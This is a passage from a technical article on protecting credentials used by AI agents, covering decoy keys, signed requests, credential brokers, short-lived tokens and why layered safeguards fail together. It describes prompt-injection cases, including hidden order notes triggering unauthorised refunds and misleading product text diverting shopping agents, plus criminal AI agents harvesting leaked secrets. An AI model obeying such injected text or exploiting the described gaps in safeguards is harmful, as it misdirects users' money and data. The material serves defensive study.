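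A random API key has no theme to redirect, so these results probably do not extend to keys. Decoys might help more with PINs, which can leak through the avoidance that Fairoze and colleagues found. If an operator marked one real PIN and four fakes as secret, the model might avoid all five, and an attacker who worked out all five would still have to guess which one was real. Nobody seems to have tested this.

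### Training a model on decoys

An operator could also fine-tune a model on examples that contain both real and fake secrets. The training could teach the model to protect the real secret while using or discussing other strings normally, or to give attackers a fake one. A literature search found no controlled test of either kind of training, so the expected benefits are conjecture.

The closest case found is *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), in which researchers fine-tuned models to hold a secret and resist attempts to extract it. In one version, the model learned a secret word that never appeared in its training data or prompt. But the researchers built these models to study ways of extracting secrets, not to compare training with and without decoys.

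More encouragingly, Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini using rules that included a ban on revealing passwords, and showed that a model can learn to protect secrets given in its instructions. They did not show that adding decoys would help.

In a controlled test, researchers would train two copies of one model on the same number of examples, with decoys in only one set. They would then give both copies new secrets in new formats and measure how often each disclosed the real secret and how often it disclosed a decoy. To detect needless refusals, they would also measure how often each copy failed to use the right credential for its work.

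Training a model to give out decoys could also backfire. If the context holds five keys and the model gives out four freely, the one it withholds must be real. Holtzman and West accidentally found a similar pattern. When they told Sonnet 4.6 to avoid any hint of its secret word, it set 10 or 11 of 15 stories in a lighthouse. When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room instead. Someone who had read several stories could have worked out the secret from the absence of lighthouses.

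Training examples should contain only invented secrets. A real one could end up in the model's weights, and the operator would then have to replace the credential or retrain the model.

### Markers that measure memorisation

Markers in training data look much like decoy credentials, but their purpose is to show whether a model has learned them. The owner of a collection of text inserts a unique random string into it. One way to test a model later is to compare the probability it gives the marker with the probabilities it gives 999 other random strings of the same kind. A model that was not trained on the marker would rank it first only about once in 1,000 tries.

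*Winter Soldier* (2025) treats such markers as the most effective way to implant a secret sequence in a language model, but also the easiest to detect. A developer who stops the model from reproducing memorised text can also filter the marker out of its answers. The test then fails even though the model has learned the marker.

A marker gives no access and does not protect the credentials around it. If a model repeats one, this shows that the model can memorise a string under those training conditions, but not that anyone has stolen a key or that the model would reveal a secret in its context.

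### What decoys cost

Juels and Rivest could assume that legitimate users would never see a honeyword, but an AI agent reads everything in its context. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt but used the decoy it found on the debugging page, and lost its access. In another, an agent running a different model saw the decoy and did not use it. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to undo, such as the 15-minute suspension in these tests.

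Labelling the real key would prevent such mistakes, but anything that identifies it to the agent can also identify it to an attacker. Operators can avoid this conflict by having the tool software supply the real key, as in Chauhan and Revankar's design.

Decoys raise fewer false alarms than most other safeguards because nobody is likely to type a long random key by accident. Chauhan and Revankar's decoy detector raised no alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, though with a sample of that size the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million prompts. The operator's own software could also cause false alarms, for instance when a secret scanner finds a decoy and tests whether it works.

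Finally, if a decoy ends up in public code, a model trained on that code might repeat it to a programmer, who could set off the alarm by trying it. This risk seems plausible, but the closest study, *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026), does not test it. Dai and Dong fed true but useless facts to a program that was trying to copy GPT-4.1 by questioning it. The copy's agreement with the original fell by 6.2% on average, mainly because the program wasted questions on those facts.

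Operators can limit the problem by using a different decoy in each place and replacing decoys regularly. An alarm from an old decoy is then less likely to mean a new break-in, and an alarm from a current one shows which file or prompt leaked.

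## Signed requests and other ways to make a leaked credential useless

Operators use filters, classifiers, probes and decoys to prevent or detect leaks. They can also assume that a credential will eventually leak and limit what a thief can do with it. Proof of possession, narrow permissions, short lifetimes and quick revocation all help, and a credential broker can keep the signing key away from the model.

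### Signatures and message authentication codes

A message authentication code (MAC) and a digital signature are short strings that a program computes from a message and a key. The receiver uses either one to check that the message came from someone with the right key and that nobody has changed it.

With a message authentication code (MAC), the sender and the receiver share one secret key. The sender runs the message and the key through a hash function and attaches the result. The receiver repeats the calculation and checks that the results match. Someone without the key cannot produce the right result for a new message, even after seeing many old messages and their results. But a thief can steal the key from either side, and neither side can prove to an outsider which of them wrote a message.

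A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps the private key and gives out the public key, which can check signatures but not make them. In a toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, the public key is the pair of numbers 77 and 7, and the private key is 43. Suppose the hash of the message is 5. The signer raises 5 to the power 43 and divides by 77, and the remainder, 26, is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 26 to the power 7 and dividing by 77, which leaves a remainder of 5, the same as the hash. If someone has changed the message, its hash is almost certainly a different number and the check fails.

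Working out the private key requires factoring 77, which is easy. Real RSA keys commonly use 617-digit numbers, which nobody knows how to factor. Many newer systems use Ed25519, which relies on different arithmetic but also has a private and a public key. A service that checks digital signatures needs to store only public keys, so a thief who copies its key list cannot sign anything with it.

The standard for signed web requests, the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures* (2024), allows both methods and calls both of them signatures. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, publishes many of the internet's technical standards.)

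### One request, sent two ways

Suppose a shop's support bot refunds a customer €20 by sending a request to a payment service. The bot's software includes a bearer token in the request, and the service pays if the token is valid for refunds.

Anyone who finds that request in a log has the token. They can write new requests with other amounts and other customers, from any computer, until the token expires or someone cancels it. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes thieves doing this on a large scale. According to Amazon, the thieves' AI agents took API keys from exposed AI applications for about a month, checked which ones worked and pooled them to pay for the model that ran the thefts.

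With proof of possession, the model still decides on the refund, but a separate program signs the request with a key that the model never receives. The IETF standard lets the two sides choose which parts of a request to sign. Sigilum's *signing profile*, one company's version of the standard for AI agents, requires the method, the address and a hash of the body, along with headers that identify the agent. It also includes the time, a one-time number and the name of the key. For the refund, the main parts would be:

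| Signed part | In this request | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Method | POST, which submits data | Turning one kind of operation into another |
| Address | The payment service's refund function | Sending the request to another service or function |
| Hash of the body | A fingerprint of "order 1187, €20" | Changing the order or the amount |
| Time | 10:15:00 on 5 December | Using the request much later |
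| One-time number | A long random string | Using the request twice |

The signing program writes these parts in a fixed format and signs the text. The payment service rebuilds the same text from the request it received, looks up the public key by name and checks the signature. It also hashes the body and compares the result with the signed hash. It rejects the request if the time is too old or the one-time number has already appeared. Checking for repeated numbers takes little memory. A service that handles 100 requests a second and accepts signatures up to five minutes old has to store 30,000 of them.

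A thief's options are now much narrower.

| What the thief copies | With a bearer token | With a signed request |
|---|---|---|
| One request from a log | Can make any request the token allows | Can only repeat the same request, which the service rejects |
| One request before it arrives | The same | Can deliver it first, so the customer gets the intended refund once |
| The model's whole context | The same, if the token is in it | Gets no key, if the signing program kept it out |
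| The signing key | Does not apply | Can make any request the key's owner could make |

The protection from signed requests depends on what the operator signs and what the service enforces. If the signature leaves out the body, someone who intercepts the request can change an amount from €20 to €2,000. If the service still accepts an old bearer token for programs that nobody has updated, a thief can use that token without signing the request.

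### Tokens tied to a key

Many services already use OAuth tokens, and their operators would rather not replace them. An extension called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) ties such a token to a key. When requesting a token, the client proves that it holds a private key, and the server ties the token to a fingerprint of the matching public key. With every later request, the client sends the token and a signed statement containing the method, the address, the time, a one-time number and a hash of the token. The service accepts the token only if the key used to sign the statement matches the fingerprint, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it.

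DPoP does not sign the request body. Encryption normally protects the body in transit, but not from a program that handles the request before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, also point out that general standards like DPoP leave each deployment to decide which services may accept a token and how to handle repeated use. For payments, they use a stricter token that works once, for one payment company and one shopping cart.

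Mutual TLS is another option, and an operator can use it together with signed requests. Each side of an encrypted connection proves its identity with a certificate, so a client without an accepted certificate cannot connect. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that mutual TLS protects a message as it travels between two services, whereas a signature stays with the message, so anyone with the public key can check it later, after it has passed through relays, queues or logs.

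### Signing prompts, tool calls and reasoning

A signature proves which key signed a request, but not why the model made it. An instruction from a hostile web page can lead to the same request as an instruction from the user, so some researchers want to sign the instructions too.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, give the example of an agent that reads "Verify system integrity by locating authentication credentials" while analysing documents. The wording does not show whether this is a real step in the work or an attacker's addition. They propose giving every prompt a signature that covers its text, its identity, the prompt it came from and a policy. When an agent splits "analyse quarterly sales data" into smaller tasks, each task carries the signature of the prompt it came from and a copy of the user's original request.

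The policy lists what a prompt may use, what it may not use and any other limits. A new prompt may use only what its parent, the tool and the organisation all allow, and it inherits all their prohibitions. Suppose the user's prompt allows the sales database and the report folder but forbids credentials, while a search tool allows the sales database and the customer records. If the organisation adds no restriction, a search prompt may use only the sales database, and credentials stay forbidden in every prompt the agent derives from it.

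Rajagopalan and Rao prove that permissions can never grow along such a chain, because combining policies in this way can only remove permissions. The result holds however the model behaves, provided that software checks every call and the user's original policy is right. An attacker can still misuse whatever the policy permits. To catch such misuse, Rajagopalan and Rao suggest having a language model judge whether a task has drifted from the original request, but this judgement is uncertain, like that of any other classifier.

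They protect the agent's memory with a chain of hashes. After each step, the software calculates

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ σ ‖ result)

Here Hₙ is the previous hash, σ is the signature on the tool call, and ‖ means concatenation. If someone changes an old result, every later hash will be wrong, which reveals the tampering. But if a tool fetches a page containing hostile instructions, the chain records the page with those instructions intact.

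In their evaluation, the system detected every attack in a set that covered six categories and raised no false alarms. The system runs on a platform from Rajagopalan's company, MACAW Security. The set contained representative attacks, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the system would detect an attacker who has studied it and works within its permissions.

Signing tool calls and reasoning serves a different purpose from signing requests. A signed tool call shows which agent asked for an action and lets an auditor check that nobody has altered the record. A signed reasoning record shows that a particular model service produced the text, but not that the reasoning was sound or that it truly explains the action. Anthropic's API, for example, signs Claude's reasoning blocks and checks the signature when a developer sends them back.

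Companies have deployed these defences unevenly. Amazon Web Services has used MACs to authenticate requests for well over a decade. Google, OpenAI and Adobe have adopted a standard for signing AI-generated content, but Rajagopalan and Rao note that it covers models' outputs and not their inputs. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, lets an agent sign the card that describes it but defines no integrity fields for the messages themselves. AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, signs each purchase. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also cite a proposal to sign tool calls in MCP. Rajagopalan and Rao knew of no earlier system that gave prompts a cryptographic identity with guarantees about inherited policies.

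### Keeping the credential outside the model

A signing program outside the model is one form of credential broker. Other brokers hold an ordinary API key and add it to the request just before sending it, which helps when the receiving service does not support signatures. However, the request still carries a bearer credential after it leaves the broker.

Kenney and colleagues tested a broker of this kind, their employer's Security Vault, in September 2026. The vault stores a record, called a connector, for each outside service. The record contains the service's address, the credential and the header the credential belongs in. The agent's code receives only the connector's name. When the code sends a request to the connector's address, the vault adds the credential outside the sandbox, the closed environment where the code runs.

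Two experiments ran inside the sandbox, one with a connector for GitHub and the other with a connector for FRED, an economic data service. Each of the 16 probes had a secure outcome defined in advance. Some probes looked for the credential in the code's environment variables, in 12 common file locations and in the code's own copy of the request. Others sent requests to websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and to an unrelated API, to see whether the vault would attach the credential to the wrong request.

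All 16 probes had the expected outcome. GitHub accepted a request that the code had sent without a credential, so the vault must have supplied one. The websites that echo requests back returned no credential, and OpenAI's API returned an error for missing authentication. The sandbox also could not reach the internal addresses where cloud machines usually obtain their own credentials. Without that restriction, code could have bypassed the vault and obtained access directly from the cloud.

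The FRED connector failed because FRED expects its key in the web address, but the vault was configured to put it in a header, so FRED rejected the request. Kenney and colleagues fairly count this as a configuration fault with a secure outcome, but it weakens half of the study. They explain that a test like this needs a request that succeeds, because a sandbox with no working connection would pass all the leak checks. Only the GitHub experiment had a successful authenticated request, so the clean results from the FRED experiment do not show that an active credential stayed where it belonged.

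Kenney and colleagues also left two likely leak routes untested. A service can answer a request by redirecting it to another address, and a poorly designed broker might send the credential there too. An attacker who controls the approved service receives the credential whenever the broker sends a normal request. They also did not examine how the vault encrypts its secrets or whether its logs are complete. They acknowledge that sixteen hand-picked probes cannot give a failure rate.

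The design still has a clear advantage over hiding a credential that is already in the agent's environment. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* describes a version of Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub projects. It could remove secrets from the environment of the commands it ran, but its file-reading tool lacked this protection and could read the API key from the system's record of the agent's environment. Kenney and colleagues read the equivalent record in their sandbox and found no credential.

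The broker mostly protects the credential itself. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats from 1 to 25 by likelihood and impact, before and after adding the vault. The scores are their own judgement, but the pattern is plausible. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for replay of a long-lived token fell from 20 to 8. Prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12. A connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because a broker that holds an administrator's key will still carry out requests that need administrator access.

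### Narrow permissions

The damage an intruder can do with a working credential depends mainly on the permissions its owner gave it. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an intruder who controlled two service principals, accounts for programs in Microsoft's cloud. The intruder used one to map the victim's systems for about 15.5 hours and the other to attempt more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations within 35 minutes. In the worst seven minutes, the intruder tried more than 100 times to delete storage accounts, and most of the targeted accounts were lost.

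The cloud platform carried out these deletions because the account's roles permitted them. Extra login checks for employees would not have helped, since programs do not go through them. Separate locks on some resources stopped part of the destruction. The client secret for one of the accounts had appeared in a public GitHub post, though Microsoft could not confirm that the intruder got in that way.

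For a support bot, narrow permissions might mean a token that can read orders and issue refunds of up to €50 but cannot delete customers or create new tokens. The service or the broker has to enforce these limits, because telling the model to keep refunds within €50 does not restrict what someone can do with a stolen token.

### Five minutes from search to theft

An operator who knows about a leak can revoke the credential so that it stops working for everyone, but an attacker may use it first. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes attackers who used AI agents to search GitHub for application secrets, the passwords that programs use to log in to cloud services.

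*AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a Help Net Security article sponsored by GitGuardian, gives the fullest retelling of one case. An agent found a secret and used it to log in to the victim's Microsoft cloud as the application the secret belonged to. Five minutes after the search began, the agent started copying data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store other secrets. A batch of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface, but it succeeded with the right version about 28 seconds later.

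Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) rightly notes that the five minutes come from one observed case and are not an average. Accounts differ on which software was used. GitGuardian's article says the case was part of a campaign that used ARTEX, a free program for automated security testing that criminals have adopted. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* reports that Microsoft attributed the case only to agentic tools in general.

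The time in this case was measured from the start of the search. The secret may have been public for minutes or years before that, so nobody can tell from the case how long an owner has after a leak. The owner has to revoke the secret before the next search finds it, without knowing when that search will come. Once the search begins, five minutes is too short for a person to read an alert, ask a colleague and wait for permission. In the destruction case, too, the worst of the damage was done within seven minutes. Revocation therefore has to be automatic for any credential that could be used to do serious harm, with a target of seconds or a few minutes after detection.

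Deleting a leaked secret from the code does not make it useless. In a test by GitGuardian, an ARTEX agent without a dedicated secret scanner searched a simulated code repository that contained nine planted credentials. It found eight in every run in which it investigated, and began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for a general security review. One was a key that its supposed owner had deleted in the next change, but which remained in the code's history. The model refused to use the credentials it found, so the test covers only the search.

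Revoking a credential can also break the programs that rely on it, so GitGuardian advises identifying those programs first. This is easier if the operator already has a list of them and has given each program its own credential, so that revoking one does not break the others. Leaving a stolen credential active can do more harm than revoking it. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that thieves used stolen Microsoft secrets to publish malicious software in May 2026, that Microsoft apparently never replaced the secrets, and that the same group then seems to have used them to compromise 73 more repositories.

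Revocation can also come too late to remove an intruder. During a large attack through the software company ConnectWise in October 2026, intruders used stolen application credentials to enter other companies' cloud accounts. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the intruders added new secrets to one of these accounts, set to expire in 2028. Cancelling the original credential would have left those secrets working, so the owner also has to look for keys, accounts and roles that the intruder created.

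### Short lifetimes

Expiry disables a leaked token even when nobody notices the leak. Suppose a token lasts an hour, leaks at a random moment before it expires, and a thief needs five minutes to use it. The token will still work 92% of the time. A ten-minute token will work half the time, and a five-minute token practically never.

A one-hour lifetime protects well against a thief who searches old logs and code, but does little against one who is already watching for leaks. The protection against old leaks matters a great deal because many leaked credentials keep working for years. A short lifetime no longer helps if a refresh token leaks too, because the thief can then obtain new tokens at will.

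Infobae reports that Microsoft recommends managed identities where services support them. With managed identities, the cloud platform verifies the identity of a program running on its machines and gives it short-lived tokens, so developers have no permanent secret to leave in a repository. An intruder who can run code on the same machine may still be able to request a token, so the vault study checked that its sandbox could not request one.

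### When a valid signature approves a harmful request

None of these measures prevents a model with legitimate access from misusing it, and an attacker can cause such misuse without obtaining a credential. Suppose a customer hides an instruction in the note on an order, and the support bot asks the broker for a refund of €2,000 to someone else's account. The broker signs the request. Its method and address are the usual ones, the hash matches the body, the time is current and the one-time number is new, so every check succeeds and the payment service pays.

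Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority acts on instructions from someone who lacks it. Two papers from autumn 2026 measured how easily it happens in systems that use signatures.

Louck and colleagues studied AP2, a protocol in which the user signs an intention such as "buy these running shoes in size 10", the merchant signs the shopping cart, and the user's wallet signs the payment. Louck and colleagues put misleading text in the product descriptions, which the merchant controls, to try to divert a shopping agent that ran on the small Gemini models in AP2's sample code.

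In 90% of trials, the agent looked up another customer's payment methods. In 56%, it put together a validly signed cart that did not match what the user had been shown. The subtlest attack used only a factual claim about stock or about how one product related to another, with no instructions, and moved the agent to a more expensive item in 73.3% of trials. This kind of attack worked on all seventeen Google models tested but succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one model from another company, so models can apparently learn to resist it.

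AP2's security document describes preventing prompt injection as infeasible and relies on limits, such as a maximum price, that software checks before payment. But the sample agent for purchases with a person present sets no limits, and the software treats an empty list of limits as having no violations.

In Louck and colleagues' defence, the agent no longer supplies the customer's identity when it looks up payment methods. The software takes the identity from the current session, and it also compares each item in the cart with the listing that the user saw. These checks stopped the lookup of other customers' payment methods and the mismatched carts, with no false alarms. They cannot detect the misleading factual claim, because the cart matches a real listing, so the user must confirm any spending that the original request did not authorise.

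A broker can use the same idea. In the refund example, it could take the customer and the account from the original order and let the model choose only the amount, up to a limit. The injected instruction could still cause an unjustified refund, but the money could not go to a stranger. Kenney and colleagues recommend that fixed rules outside the model check the service, the operation, its arguments and the user's rights, and that a person approve transfers, deletions and publications. However, people missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so it is better to require approval only for a few serious actions.

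Chen, Zhu and colleagues studied signing the user's requirements when several agents share a task. One agent records each requirement as an exact quotation from the request and a rule that software can check. The software signs the list. Other agents then work on the task, and the software checks their final decision against the list before carrying it out.

The method worked well against changes made after signing. With the model Qwen3-8B, signed lists cut the share of decisions that broke a requirement from 69.4% to 9.0% across the attacks in the main test. When an intermediary altered a signed list on its way between agents, the altered list never led to a harmful decision. Chen, Zhu and colleagues then planted one hostile line where it could influence the agent that writes the list, so that the list already contained the error when the software signed it.

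| Model | Broken requirements, no attack | Broken requirements, one hostile line | Harmless requests refused by an added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 22.2% |

Every harmful decision under this attack followed from a list of requirements that was wrong before the software signed it. The signature then protected the attacker's version as reliably as it would have protected the user's. These are small models on artificial tasks, so the percentages will not carry over to a leading model in a real company, but the order of events would be the same.

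The added check in the last column examined each list before signing. It blocked all the harmful decisions from the injected line, mostly by detecting that requirements were missing. Chen, Zhu and colleagues had taken the check's word lists from the same templates as the attacks, and they call the result a best case. Correctly completed tasks fell by less than the refusal rates suggest, apparently because many of the refused tasks would have gone wrong anyway. The drop was 8.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 2.8 for gpt-oss-20b and zero for gemma-4-12b.

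They also compared two ways of checking the final decision on the same Qwen3-8B runs. Fixed rules caught 78.7% of decisions that broke a requirement, and a language model caught 59.0%. When they supplied a perfect list of requirements, no harmful decisions remained. So for requirements that software can express as rules, the weak point was the model's interpretation of the user's words.

### The signing key becomes the secret

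Proof of possession replaces many copies of a token with one private key, which someone still has to protect. Amazon Web Services has long used signed requests, but customers keep their secret keys in files and code, and the keys leak from there. The deleted key that GitGuardian's test agent recovered was one of these secret keys.

An operator can keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages but does not release the key. An intruder on the same network may still be able to request signatures, but only while they have access, and they cannot take the key to use later. Without such a device, the operator should at least keep the key in a separate process that the agent's tools cannot read. Chen, Zhu and colleagues checked every byte they sent to their models to confirm that the key was not included, a test that takes little effort in any deployment.

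The broker also needs to identify which agent is making a request. If the agent identifies itself with a password stored in its environment, anyone who steals that password can have the broker do whatever it would do for the agent. The operator can avoid this by having the platform identify the requesting process, so the agent needs no password.

Finally, a broker puts many credentials in one place, so an attacker gains far more by breaking into it than by tricking one chatbot. The attacker would need a different method, such as stealing an administrator's login. In June 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to the secrets that its users had stored for their applications, and advised them to replace the secrets. Kenney and colleagues note that this does not prove that anyone took or used every secret. But the users could not tell which ones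 were safe.

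## The argument that layers multiply, premise by premise

The usual justification for combining these safeguards is a multiplication. If one layer misses 10% of attacks and a second layer also misses 10%, the second should stop nine-tenths of whatever gets past the first, so only 1% of attacks get past both. In general, if layers miss attacks with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and fail independently, the joint miss rate is

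p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Layers fail independently if knowing that one of them missed an attack does not change the chance that another missed it. Three such layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 0.1%, and six together miss one in a million.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the multiplication rule to language models. They assume, for illustration, that the model obeys 40% of direct prompt injections, an input classifier misses 30% and an output filter misses 50%. Then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, so 6% of the injections would succeed. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that writers of security guidance routinely recommend stacking layers for this reason without measuring whether the layers fail on different attacks.

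The calculation has five premises: the measured miss rates hold for future attacks, the layers face the same input, their misses are independent, adding a layer does not weaken another, and the attacker does not choose the case.

### Miss rates for future attacks

A layer can have entirely different miss rates against different sets of attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It blocked all 100 attack prompts that ended in a particular machine-generated suffix, but none of the 100 written in fluent sentences.

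A layer's miss rate can also change when nobody is trying to evade the layer. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 rules for blocking dangerous actions by agents. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two collections and 53% in a third, which covered cloud services and other areas that the rules did not target.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates magnifies errors in those rates. If three layers each miss 20% of attacks instead of the expected 10%, the joint miss rate is 0.8% instead of 0.1%, eight times as high. An operator can reduce the problem by measuring miss rates separately for each kind of attack and updating the expected mix of attacks, but this does not help with kinds of attack missing from the tests.

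### What each layer can see

The layers of a credential stack rarely examine the same text. An input filter reads the prompt, an output filter reads the answer, and a broker receives only the agent's requests. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate the effect with an injection hidden in a retrieved document. In their illustration, the model alone lets 80% of these injections through. A classifier on the user's prompt lowers that only to 76%, because it does not read the document. An output filter lowers it to 42%. The rate falls to 4.2% only when a separate model with no permissions reads the untrusted documents.

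A layer's miss rate therefore belongs in the product only for attacks the layer can observe. For all other attacks that rate is 100%, so including it leaves the product unchanged.

Two layers can also fail to protect the same password without missing the same attack. Suppose some attackers face only the model's refusal training and get a database password by asking for a translation of the system prompt. Others face only an output filter and get the password by asking for it in code. The filter would have caught the translated prompt, which contains the password in plain form, and the model might have refused the request for the password in code, so the two layers together could stop both attacks.

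Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore separate three measurements. The first is whether attackers can get past each layer to reach the same goal, using a different prompt for each. The second is whether both layers miss the same prompt, which is what the product rule is about. The third is what gets through when someone attacks the assembled stack. None of these results can substitute for another, because layers run in sequence and some change what later ones receive.

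### Correlated misses

When two layers do face the same attacks, one number describes how far their misses overlap. Give a layer a score of 1 for each attack it misses and 0 for each attack it stops, and do the same for the other layer. The correlation between the two sets of scores is φ (phi), and the joint miss rate is exactly

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product rule. The square root is the two layers' standard deviations multiplied together. Multiplying it by φ gives their covariance, which is the amount by which the joint miss rate exceeds the product rule's estimate. If φ is 0, the product rule is correct.

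Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks and φ is 0.4. The joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.046, or 4.6%, instead of the 1% expected if the layers missed attacks independently. A φ of 0.4 is realistic, since Yang found a median of 0.43 between pairs of language-model judges.

The same correlation does more damage, relative to the prediction, when the layers are better.

| φ | Joint miss rate, both layers miss 10% | Joint miss rate, both layers miss 1% |
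|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 0.41% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 0.70% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

At a φ of 0.1, which looks negligible, two layers that each miss 1% of attacks together let through about 11 times as many as the product of their miss rates predicts.

With three or more layers, the φ values for every pair do not determine the joint miss rate, so an operator has to count joint misses directly. Suppose three layers each miss half of all attacks, and φ is 0 for every pair. The product rule gives a joint miss rate of 12.5%. But if every attack gets past either exactly one layer or all three, and these four outcomes are equally likely, the rate is 25%. If every attack instead gets past either exactly two layers or none, and those four outcomes are equally likely, the rate is zero.

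### Why hard cases are enough

Layers that share no code, data or supplier will still have overlapping misses if some attacks are harder to stop than others.

Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and each layer misses 2% of them. The other 10% are hard and each layer misses 82% of those. Within each group, the two layers fail independently. Each layer's overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10%. The joint miss rate is

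0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.0676

or about 6.8%, nearly seven times the product. Almost all of it comes from the hard group. The corresponding φ is 0.64, although nothing connects the layers except the attacks themselves.

Adding more layers of the same kind lowers the joint miss rate slowly. A third layer brings it down to 5.5%. With ten layers it is still about 1.4%, whereas the product rule gives one in ten billion.

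### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when some proposed protecting critical systems by having several teams write the same program separately. The system would run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

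Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million new tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

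The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst gave the right results on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 tests, when there would have been about 126 such tests if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed.

Program 8 failed on 323 tests, and program 20, written at the other university, failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. The φ for this pair is only 0.59, because φ cannot reach 1 when one program fails more often than the other. A moderate φ between two layers with different miss rates can therefore mean that one layer catches everything the other does.

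About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program, and the specification did not cause these shared faults. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

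Some supporters of the technique disputed the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper limits its result to one small program and concludes that several versions may be less reliable than the product rule predicts, not that they are useless.

### The theory of shared difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why independent work need not lead to independent failures. They imagine a large population of programmers and define θ(x) as the share of them whose program would fail on input x. An input with a high θ is a hard one. The chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a random input is the average of θ. Two programs, chosen separately, both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

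P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance. The product rule gives only E[θ]², so the error in the product rule is exactly the variance of the difficulty. In the example with easy and hard attacks, θ is 0.02 for 90% of attacks and 0.82 for the rest. Its average is 0.1 and its variance is 0.0576, and 0.01 + 0.0576 is the 6.76% found above.

Because a variance is zero only if every value is the same, Eckhardt and Lee's programs fail independently only if every input that occurs is equally hard. It is hard to think of a set of attacks on credentials that meets this condition. For example, a plain request for a password and a request for its digits in coded form are not equally hard for any filter that reads text.

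An operator might object that this theory describes programs of one kind, while a credential stack deliberately mixes different kinds of safeguard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to cover this case, and showed that using different development methods lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, then

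P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the combination then works better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

Suppose an output filter misses 82% of encoded leaks, which make up a tenth of attacks, and 2% of all other attacks. A judge that reads the agent's actions misses 82% of a different tenth, in which the agent appears to have the user's permission, and 2% of all other attacks. Each misses 10% of attacks overall, but together they miss only about 0.36%, well below the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. This is the best reason for mixing kinds of safeguard. But the layers must be weak against different attacks, and layers that work differently may still share the same weaknesses.

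Testing can also make the layers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. An operator who tunes every layer on the same list of attacks could run into the same problem, because all the layers would then be weak against the attacks missing from the list.

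An operator also cannot easily confirm a very small product of miss rates by experiment. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that tests cannot establish independence where failures are extremely rare, and that the arguments for assuming it are too weak. Four layers that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in 100 million if their misses were independent. To support that figure, a tester would need to run about 300 million attacks without any getting past all four layers.

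### One fault that disables several layers

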